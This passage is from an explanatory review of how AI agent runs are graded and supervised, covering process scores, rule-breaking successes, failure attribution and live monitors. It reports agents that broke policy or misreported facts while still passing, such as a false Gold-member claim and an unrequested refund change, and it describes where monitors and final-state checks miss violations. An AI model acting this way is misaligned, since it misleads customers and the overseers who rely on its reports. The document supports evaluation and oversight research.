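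|---|---|---|---|
| A | One extra call | Sound | Compliant |
| B, at an airline that requires the customer lookup first | No extra calls | Sound | Breaks a rule |
| A run that guesses the Friday flight number instead of searching | One call fewer than the reference | Unsound | Compliant, unless the policy requires a search |
| D | Three wasted calls | Unsound until the agent notices its mistake | Breaks a rule if other bookings must never change |

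### How AgentLens grades passing runs

In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the quality of runs that pass. They collected 2,614 runs of the coding agent OpenHands, using eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They needed at least five passing runs to build a reference for a task, and 47 tasks had enough. This left 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed and 679 failed.

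The software first labels each step as exploration (searching and reading), implementation (editing source files), verification (running tests and checking edits) or orchestration (bookkeeping and reasoning). The label depends on earlier steps, so reading a test file is exploration if the agent hasn't edited anything yet, but it can be verification afterwards. To check the labels, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 steps. They reached a consensus on 192, and the software's labels matched the consensus on 93.8% of those.

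The software then merges passing runs of the same task into one graph, much as Sharma, Mittal and Hu do with screenshots. Equivalent steps, such as two similar searches or two reads of overlapping lines, become a single node. The graph never includes the run being scored. The software uses four signals to compare that run with the graph.

| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | Overlap with the reference's steps, in roughly the same order | 0.20 |
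| Coverage | Share of the reference's steps that appear in the run, in any order | 0.15 |
| Coherence | Progress from exploring to editing to testing, with few reversals or repeats | 0.30 |
| Temporal profile | Similarity to the reference in the mix of labels early, midway and late in the run | 0.35 |

Each signal is on a scale of 0 to 100, and the weighted sum is the run's combined score. For coherence, the software looks at each transition from one step to the next:

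coherence = forward / (forward + backward) × (1 − retries / transitions)

Here "forward" counts moves such as going from exploring to editing, "backward" counts moves such as going from testing back to exploring, and "retries" counts blind repeats of an action. A run with ten transitions, including four forward moves, one backward move and two blind retries, has a coherence of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or 64 on the common scale.

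Sahoo and colleagues use a second score to sort passing runs into tiers. It keeps alignment, coverage and coherence but weights them differently, replaces the temporal profile with two other comparisons of the run's stages with the reference's, and adds 10 points for passing. They call a passing run "ideal" if it scores at least 70, "lucky" if it scores below 47, and "solid" otherwise.

By this measure, 229 of the passing runs were ideal (20.2%), 785 were solid (69.1%) and 122 were lucky (10.7%). The lucky share varied widely between models.

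| Model | Pass rate | Rank by pass rate | Rank by quality of passing runs | Lucky share of passing runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7 | 4 | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 6 | 5 | 15.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 4 | 7 | 19.4% |
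| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% |

Every model's rank differs between the two measures, although the top two only swap places. GPT-4o rises from last to third. Easier tasks don't fully explain its rise, since the quality ranking is the same on the 22 tasks that every model solved at least once. But the ranking reflects only how tidy GPT-4o's successful runs are, and it succeeds about a third of the time.

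Two runs on one task, fixing a bug in the Requests software library, both passed but differed in ways the score is meant to capture. GPT-4o scored 88 after it found the faulty line, fixed it, added a test and ran the relevant tests. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33 after it made an edit and stopped after four steps without testing it.

### Doubts about the "lucky" label

Sahoo and colleagues attribute 42 of the lucky runs to brute force, 41 to incomplete fixes, 19 to short solutions that the agent never tested and 5 to excessive exploration. The other 15 were valid alternative approaches. In one of these, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug, fixed it and tested the fix, but the run scored only 37 because it covered 11.3% of the reference's steps. Leaving out these 15 lowers the share of lucky runs from 10.7% to 9.4%.

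These 15 runs support the complaint that process scores penalise originality, but unusual routes aren't always penalised. About half of all passing runs took an unusual but orderly route, and these typically counted as solid.

The "incomplete fixes" are also uncertain. The software assigns every category automatically, and it assigns this one based on low overlap with the reference's edits, without a reviewer checking whether anything is missing. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the Requests task, which produced 16 of the 122 lucky runs, but its log includes a new script for reproducing the bug and no edit to the library. If that log is complete, the agent didn't fix the bug, and the pass probably came from a faulty test or a recording error.

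Lucky runs contained repeating cycles of actions less often than ideal runs did (15.6% compared with 41.5%), even though the word "lucky" suggests an agent repeating itself until something works. This may be because ideal runs tend to be longer and more thorough. Blind retries were also slightly less common in lucky runs, but they wasted far more steps when they occurred (11.4 compared with 2.7). The paper lists missing verification as a fault in 94.3% of lucky runs, but by its own counts 65 of the 122 contained at least one verification step.

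Another problem is that the score was designed to separate passing runs from failing ones, not to measure luck. Sahoo and colleagues chose the combination of four weights that best separated the two groups in a pilot set of 278 runs. They took the cutoff for "lucky" from the same pilot, rounded it up and applied it to the second score, which has different components. A lucky run is therefore roughly one that passed but looks like a failure, which is a reason to read its transcript. To measure luck, researchers could rerun the same tasks and see whether agents with lucky passes fail more often the next time.

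The merged reference isn't the best method, even for separating passes from failures. Its combined score has an AUROC of 0.766, while comparing each run with its closest single passing run gives 0.805. AUROC is roughly the chance that a random passing run scores higher than a random failing one, so guessing would give 0.5. The merged graph's advantage is that it shows where a run left the known routes and which steps were wasted.

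The results also depend on which runs go into the graph. In a pilot test on one task, Sahoo and colleagues merged ten sets of four runs, and the average AUROC ranged from 0.667 to 1. When they rebuilt the references for the main data without other runs by the model being scored, the lucky share fell to 8.3%. It rose to 9.2% when they also removed lucky runs from the references. The model rankings were more stable than the lucky share, so the broad comparison between models is more trustworthy than the label on any one run.

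### Luck and repeated attempts

Testers who prefer to grade results can deal well with luck by requiring several passes in a row, as pass^k does. A guess that works 60% of the time has only a 13% chance of working four times in a row. If the tester also changes the names and dates each time, the agent can't keep passing with the same guess. Repeated tests can therefore reveal an unreliable method without anyone judging the agent's route.

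Checking for good habits is a weaker test. *Done, But Still Working* (2026), a study of when coding agents should stop, examined the first test the agent passed in each of 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B. In about half the runs, the agent had chosen the file or module that contained the hidden tests used for grading, and 72% of those patches were correct. When it had run other project tests or only its own script, 60% were correct. Choosing the right tests is a sign of a sound method, but more than a quarter of the patches were wrong even when the agent did so.

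Repeating runs doesn't help when the grader accepts unsupported work. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks for "unearned" passes, which don't demonstrate the ability the test is meant to measure. In one such pass, an agent said an artwork was number 17 on a published list, although the page it had fetched contained no list entries. A lucky pass isn't necessarily unearned, because an agent can work inefficiently and still solve the task properly.

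This kind of judgement is difficult even for people. When two of the paper's authors classified 39 runs as legitimate or unearned, they agreed on 34, but their kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.25.

### Successful runs that break rules

Repeating a task doesn't expose rule-breaking either, because an agent can skip the same required check on every run and still pass them all. The tester has to examine what the agent did and said.

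Cao and colleagues evaluated runs from three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four attempts per task. They used GPT-5 to judge each run against six conditions. The agent had to follow the policy, describe it correctly, report data correctly, do what it said it had done, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. A run that passed the benchmark but failed any of these conditions counted as a "corrupt success".

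| Model | Retail: passed | Retail: passed and met all six conditions | Airline: passed | Airline: passed and met all six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

The rate of corrupt successes ranged from 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral-Large-3. The extra conditions also reversed the ranking of Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on retail tasks. GPT-5 passed all four attempts on 58% of retail tasks, but did so without any violation on only 24%.

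More efficient agents did not necessarily follow the policy more often. On airline tasks, Mistral-Large-3 took an average of 26 seconds and GPT-5 took 147, but Mistral-Large-3 followed the policy in 36% of its runs, compared with 84% for GPT-5.

Many of the violations would matter to a customer or an airline. In one run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but described the customer as a Gold member when handing the case to a human. The database hadn't changed, so the run passed. In another, Kimi-K2-Thinking moved a customer to the correct flight but said it left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m. The customer had also asked for the refund as a travel certificate, and when the system refused, the agent sent it to a gift card without asking.

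The evidence that these violations are real is fairly strong. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes on airline tasks and confirmed 124. Their review could catch false alarms but not violations the judge missed. Another limitation is that GPT-5 was judging its own runs.

But the headline figures don't show how often agents took forbidden actions. Failures to follow the policy made up only 24–35% of the violations in those 131 runs, depending on the model. Many of the others were false statements, and a few weren't the agent's fault.

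In one such case, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel a customer's ticket and offered a new booking instead. The customer accepted, but the same message ended the simulated conversation before the agent could book anything. Cao and colleagues count the missing booking as a violation but attribute it to the test software. The agent had also made a real mistake earlier, when it tried to transfer the customer after they had refused a transfer. If the agent had made the booking, the benchmark would have failed the run because the expected database contained no new reservation. A result check can therefore miss a violation and penalise a legitimate alternative in the same task.

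*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) found far fewer violations, using software to check agents' function calls against written rules. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, 95–99% of successful runs broke none of the rules in the software, because a forbidden change often makes the final database wrong too. The software checks only function calls, so it wouldn't catch a wrong departure time.

The figure was higher on AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in the data that agents read. There, 71 of 570 successful runs included a forbidden call. In 26 of the 71, however, the user had asked for the forbidden change, so some of these violations may come from overly strict rules. The apparent rate of rule-breaking depends on which rules the tester checks and whether breaking them leaves a trace in the final state.

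### Harm that the agent reverses

Run D's change to ZX7 leaves no trace once the agent has undone it. In *NFTBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a check can miss violations during a run. They tested 15 models on 213 tasks involving NFTs, digital tokens that record ownership on a blockchain. Their full check replays each run and applies the task's rules to every transaction.

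Of the 3,195 runs, a check of the final state accepted 63 that the full check rejected. Comparing the start of each run with its end caught 40 of these and missed the other 23. Both methods therefore rarely missed violations, the first in about 2% of all runs and the second in under 1%.

The same comparison of start and end missed most temporary changes. Wang and colleagues built 254 runs in which the agent gave another account permission to transfer a token and later withdrew that permission. The comparison missed 239 of them, while the full check caught them all. In a real market, the other account could have taken the token while it had permission.

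Simulations can hide this kind of risk. In a test with only one customer, nobody else can take ZX7's old seat before the agent moves the booking back, so the undo always works. Passing the final check in a simulation therefore doesn't show that a temporary change would be safe in practice.

### Matching the check to the requirement

The final state is useful for each requirement to a different degree.

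| Requirement | What the final state shows | More useful checks |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Almost nothing | Counts of steps, time and cost, or of wasted actions compared with the shortest route |
| Soundness | Little from a single run | Repeated attempts with different details, or a review of the evidence behind each decision |
| Compliance | Only violations that leave a lasting change | Rules applied to every action and message |

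Similarity to a reference is an indirect measure of all three. AgentLens can flag waste and missing tests, but none of its four signals includes a rule about what the agent may do. An agent could follow a reference trajectory closely and still read a file it had no permission to open.

Combining the requirements into one average is risky, because good efficiency could then make up for a serious violation. *HarmonyGuard* (2025), a study of safety in web agents, gives a formula that avoids this:

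completion under policy = (1/N) · Σ Cᵢ · Pᵢ

For each of the N tasks, Cᵢ is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise, and Pᵢ is 1 if it followed the policy and 0 otherwise. The agent gets credit for a task only if both are 1. A tester can't work out how often that happens from the separate completion and compliance rates. If an agent completes 60% of tasks and follows the policy on 70%, it could be doing both on anywhere from 30% to 60%.

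Compliance alone isn't a good way to choose an agent either. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test on customer-management software, includes 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions. The model that followed the prohibitions most often, on 95.2% of those tasks, ranked 14th of 16 runs overall.

An all-or-nothing rule also treats every violation as equally serious. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their six conditions do this, so misquoting a baggage allowance disqualifies a run just as making an unauthorised payment does. They suggest weighting violations by risk. An airline might then fail Run D outright if the undo could have come too late to recover ZX7's seat, but only deduct points if the airline holds old seats for a few minutes after each change.

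## Can a decisive mistake be found in time to act?

Marking Run D as failed after it ends doesn't give ZX7's passenger their old seat back. People who supervise working agents want to catch the mistake earlier, but runs can last hundreds of steps, and often nobody has recorded a correct run to compare them with. Researchers have therefore tried using AI models to find the step that ruins a run. The best methods now identify that step in about half of short failed runs and a quarter of long ones, even when they can examine the whole run.

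### Divergence, first error and decisive mistake

A decisive mistake is the earliest step whose correction would have made a failed run succeed. In Run C, the first divergence, the first error and the decisive mistake all occur at step 2, where the agent opens ZX7. In a messier version of the same run, they occur at different steps.

| Step | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_policy | First divergence, harmless |
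| 2 | search_flights (Thursday) | First error |
| 3 | search_flights (Friday) | The agent corrects the error |
| 4 | get_customer | |
| 5 | get_booking ZX7 | Decisive mistake |
| 6 | change_booking ZX7 | The agent can still undo this |
| 7 | charge_fee ZX7 | The airline may be able to refund this |
| 8 | send_confirmation ZX7 | Nobody can take this back |

An alarm at step 1 would be a nuisance. Correcting step 5 would keep the run from failing, while correcting step 2 would save only one call, because the agent would probably still open the wrong booking later.

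A supervisor who misses the mistake at step 5 can still stop the agent before step 6, or tell it to undo the change before step 7. The last chance to act can therefore come well after the decisive mistake, and it matters more for preventing harm.

### Defining a decisive mistake by its correction

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a formal definition. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run τ, replace the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, keep the earlier steps, and adjust the later ones so that they follow correctly. If τₜ is the result, step t is decisive when

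Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

The difficulty is that the decisive step depends on how the later steps are adjusted. If the adjustment removes every later mistake, correcting the Thursday search at step 2 also leads to success, so step 2 becomes decisive even though the agent had already fixed that mistake. If the same agent continues with its usual weaknesses, step 5 is decisive. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by counting only errors that remain unrepaired when the run ends.

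The most direct test is to replay the run from the changed step. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do this in a simulated back office for an online shop. They restore the environment to the moment before the chosen step, execute a replacement action, and let the same agent continue on its own five times. Then they do the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo:

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

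The placebo is necessary because a restarted agent sometimes succeeds without help. When the researchers replayed the original action at random steps of 62 failed runs, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time.

Using replay this way to test every step of a 200-step run would take 2,000 continuations averaging about 100 steps each, or roughly a thousand times as many steps as the run itself. Someone also has to propose a good replacement for each step. Five continuations still give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a standard error of 22 percentage points if the true rate is 50%.

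The restored environment may also differ from the original in ways that are hard to see. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulation in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state several times and continued with a fixed program instead of a model. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the failures, and saving it removed every difference. The final grade was the same in all cases, so a tester who compared only grades would have missed the problem.

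A working airline is even harder to restore to an earlier state, because other customers keep booking seats and sent emails can't be taken back. Outside simulations, a supervisor usually has to read the transcript and judge what a correction would have changed.

### Naming the step after a failure

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the Who&When dataset to test whether AI models can make that judgement. It contains 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems answering research questions. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. This took 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure, and they were unsure about 15–30% of their own labels before discussing them.

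The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it received the whole log at once. It did best at naming the exact step when it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, but even then it was right only 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would have been right about 21% of the time for the agent and 12% for the step. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero with every method.

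Later methods do much better on this dataset. *FALAT* (2026) reports finding the exact step in 46.0% of failures by automatically generated systems, whose logs are short, and 29.1% of failures by a hand-built system with longer logs. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reaches 52.7% on both groups together. In this method, a language model maps which steps use the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects.

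In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. A second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing the table with another ranking at step 16, and the run produced the wrong total at step 19. *DeFA* correctly identified step 16 as the decisive mistake, since the retrieved table included the film. GLM-5.2, the language model *DeFA* used, found the exact step in only 17.9% of failures when it just read the whole log, so most of the improvement comes from the method.

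Newer models still miss about half of the decisive mistakes made by the automatically generated systems, even in logs of ten steps or fewer. In Zhao, Li and colleagues' *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 read the logs of 126 of these systems' failures and named the decisive step in 45.2% of them. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% in repeated tests.

### Shortcuts and disputed labels

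A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, avoids most of the expert labelling. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's developers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the new run only if it failed, so they already knew where the error was. *DeFA* found the exact step of the error in 80.3% of a sample of 300 text runs.

However, inserted errors can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in the part of the dataset from a text-game agent, the recorded reasoning stops at the faulty step, so picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. A high score on the dataset therefore doesn't prove that a method can identify why runs fail, though this result doesn't show that *DeFA* relied on such cues.

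A method can also guess the labelled step from its position in the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always naming the last step was right 96% of the time on one set of retail runs. Many of those failures were omissions, where the agent gave up too early. Choosing the last step works poorly when the diagnosis has to repair the run. Canale and Soulis found that GPT-6.1 Sol's causal repair fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points when they made it act at the last step.

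LongRCA Bench is closer to what a supervisor of long runs faces. It contains 1,140 failures that occurred as agents worked on tests of programming, travel planning and other tasks, with no inserted errors. In half of them, at least 48 steps follow the original error. In one failure, an agent treats a nightly hotel price as the total for two nights. A later check corrects the budget for food and activities but leaves the hotel price unchanged.

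| Dataset | Average length | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, first results (2025) | 22 steps | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, *DeFA* (2026) | 22 steps | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, *DeFA* (300 text runs) | 7.5 steps in the full dataset | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, best of six methods | 156 steps | 51.1% | 24.1% |

The tasks and models differ between rows, so length may not be the only reason for the low scores on LongRCA Bench. Even when any answer within five steps of the mistake counts as correct, the best method is right only 37.4% of the time. The 51.1% accuracy in identifying the role is only 10.8 points higher than the 40.3% that would come from always blaming the most common role in each group of tasks.

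People find these runs difficult too. When two annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of cases and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Experts settled the disagreements by going back to the evidence, but some runs may not have one obvious decisive step. If a model chooses a different step from the final label, that step may also be a reasonable place to correct the run.

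Under scoring by replay, any correction that works counts. If an agent skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, a correction at either step can repair the run. Canale and Soulis tested 13 models this way. The best, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points on causal repair, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For five of the 62 failures, no model found a single replacement action that repaired the run.

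### Judging whole runs

A supervisor may only need to know which runs went wrong, and can then read those in full. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) tested how well AI judges can identify such runs. Experts reviewed 1,302 runs by web agents and recorded whether each succeeded, took unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, or got stuck repeating actions. When two experts labelled the same run, they agreed on whether it had succeeded 89.3% of the time.

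The most precise of the 12 judges used GPT-4o. When it judged a run successful, the experts agreed 69.8% of the time. The benchmarks' own fixed checks were correct for 83.8% of the runs they passed, but they recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs, compared with 83.1% for the judge. Where fixed checks exist, they are the better choice for a supervisor who wants to avoid approving failed runs.

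Side effects were much harder to detect reliably. A judge based on GPT-4o mini caught 71% of the runs that the experts had marked for side effects, but only 7% of its warnings were correct. A person checking those warnings would read about 13 harmless runs for each real case. Both judges used models from 2024, and current ones may well do better, but a high detection rate can be misleading when the problem is rare.

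### Reviewing a run in progress

*DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a run in stages, so that a supervisor could stop it early. Before the run, a language model drafts six possible plans from the task description and the list of available functions. Software discards invalid plans and keeps the checkpoints that appear in a majority of the rest, along with their required order. The method needs no recorded run, and the agent can take any route between checkpoints.

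When the agent appears to reach a checkpoint, the software scores the stage on matters such as progress, safety and efficiency. It begins with fixed rules and brings in language models when earlier scores were low or uncertain. Any of three events can stop the run:

- The agent attempts an action on a list of forbidden ones.
- A stage scores below 0.40 out of 1.
- The agent makes no progress towards an available checkpoint for 16 observations.

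Shi and colleagues applied these rules to recordings of finished runs, so the rules never interrupted a working agent. On ToolSandbox, the checkpoint-scoring test by Lu, Holleis and colleagues, the rules would have stopped 17–27% of runs, depending on the model, and saved 17.74% of the agents' steps. On 39 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, they would have saved 8.40% of steps. These savings are hard to interpret because Shi and colleagues don't report how many of the stopped runs had gone on to succeed.

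At least one of those runs did succeed. An agent asked to set a reminder made four bad function calls before getting it right. ToolSandbox gave the run full marks, but one stage scored 0.272, which was low enough to stop it. Shi and colleagues present this as evidence that their method detects poor work behind a good result, and such a run might count as lucky under AgentLens. But stopping it would have left the user without a reminder. A low score on a run like this is better used to prompt a closer look than to end the run.

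The generated lists of forbidden actions are also incomplete: they contained about three-quarters of the actions that experts listed. Only the other two rules could catch the rest, perhaps after the agent had already done harm.

Simple patterns in a run give only a weak early warning. *CatchBench* tested methods that use features such as a run's length and how its steps depend on one another. On 660 τ-bench runs, no method reached an AUROC of 0.70 (guessing would give 0.5), even with the whole run. Some did better on 376 programming runs, but length and event counts alone gave 0.79 after the first quarter, because failed runs tended to be shorter. A supervisor couldn't use this signal in the same way, since nobody knows when a live run is a quarter finished.

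Language models that read the run can do more. In a second test by Canale and Soulis, a supervisor model read the run up to that point before each irreversible action. It could let the action through or replace it, but it could make only one replacement per run, and it wasn't told whether the run would fail. The test mixed the 62 failed runs with 25 successful ones.

| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Causal repair in failing runs | Intervened in successful runs |
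|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run, but even the best repaired fewer than half. They often acted at the wrong moment or chose an action that didn't help. GPT-6.1 Sol had a causal repair of 45.2 points when it diagnosed the same runs afterwards, but lost about a third of that when it worked live. It tended to step in early and make the agent read another record, and the agent could still repeat its mistake after that. The other three models that did both tasks showed no clear difference between the two.

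These results are encouraging for the cost of supervision, because no other supervisor was clearly better than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with openly available weights. But they come from one simulated shop, and most of the failures came from one agent. The test also includes only failures that the agent rarely recovered from and successes that it could nearly always repeat, so it leaves out borderline runs, where a supervisor would probably have the most trouble.

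### What each measure offers a supervisor

| Measure | When the signal arrives | Does it name a step? | What it can miss | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step accuracy under teacher forcing | Before the live run | Yes, in the recording | Everything in the live run | A reference trajectory |
| First divergence | At that step | Yes | Whether the difference matters | A reference trajectory |
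| Sequence alignment | Usually after the run | Yes, sometimes arbitrarily | Effects on the state | A reference or a process model |
| Final-state check | After the run | No | Temporary harm and effects outside the fields it covers | The required final state |
| Checkpoints | During the run | Only the stage | Harm between checkpoints | A list of required events |
| Failure attribution by a model | After a failed run | Yes, often wrongly | Errors far back in a long run | The transcript |
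| Live review by a model | Before or after each action | Yes | Mistakes that look reasonable at the time | The transcript so far |
| Rules on actions | Before the action | Yes | Harm that no rule covers | Written rules |

Optimal alignments and *DetourBench*'s count of the actions still needed give more exact answers, but they rarely suit live supervision. An optimal alignment requires the finished run, and the count requires an environment small enough to search.

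The first two measures don't work on a new task because they depend on a recording of that task. The others need less preparation but require more judgement. A supervisor can combine them, for example by using written rules for known dangers, a model for the rest, and a final-state check to catch some of what both miss.

### False alarms in long runs

A monitor that checks every step has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it flags 1% of harmless steps. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless 200-step run at least once is

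1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The monitor would interrupt about 87% of harmless runs, with an average of two false alarms per run. If 10 of 1,000 runs contained a decisive mistake and the monitor caught them all, it would also flag about 860 harmless ones. To flag only 5% of harmless runs, it could wrongly flag no more than about one step in 3,900.

An alarm that goes off at the first divergence would be much worse. The invented agent from earlier makes an error on only 5% of steps but matches the reference on just 57%, so it would set off the alarm within five steps in about 94% of runs, usually without having made an error.

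In practice, false alarms probably aren't independent, since a monitor that wrongly flags a harmless habit is likely to flag it every time. If the 1% of steps wrongly flagged all fell within a tenth of the runs, the monitor would wrongly flag at most 10% of runs. Developers should therefore report false alarms per run as well as per step.

Even an accurate supervisor can raise mostly false alarms if failures are rare. In the shop test, where 71% of runs were failing, Gemini 3.8 Flash intervened in 95% of failing runs and 8% of successful ones. If those rates stayed the same but only 5% of runs were failing, it would intervene in about 48 failing runs and 76 successful ones out of 1,000. The 8% comes from only 25 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 26%.

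The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. In the shop test, unnecessary interventions did almost no harm, because the agent usually completed the task anyway. Ending the run, as *DynSTEER*'s rules would, discards the work. Asking a person to approve the action takes some of their time, and after enough false alarms they may stop reading carefully.

### Checking irreversible actions before they happen

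The later a supervisor notices the mistake in Run C, the harder it is to fix. Once the agent has sent the wrong confirmation, even an error-free monitor can't help if it only reviews actions after they happen, so irreversible actions have to be checked before the agent takes them.

Checking only these actions also reduces false alarms. The 62 failed runs in the shop test averaged 66 steps, while runs in the live test averaged 17 points at which the supervisor had to approve an action. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per check, a monitor would flag about 48% of harmless runs if it made 66 checks per run, and about 16% if it made 17. The monitor can then skip lookups, including Run A's policy check and Run B's change of order.

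Some of these checks can be simple. Before changing a booking, the airline's software could compare the booking number in the call with the one in the customer's request. This check needs no reference trajectory and would stop Runs C and D at step 4, before anyone's flight changed. The software would have to ask for confirmation when a customer hadn't given a number.

An airline can list the functions that change something, but a web agent may use the same click to open a menu or to send a form to a stranger. An action can also have consequences that the task's grader doesn't check. Lù and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys several irrelevant products when the user asked for only one product. If the agent also buys the right product, a grader that looks only for that product will pass the run. A log of outgoing requests would show the extra orders, but only after the agent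 had placed them.

A business whose agents have to use real websites would therefore need to hold each outgoing form until a rule, a model or a person approved it.
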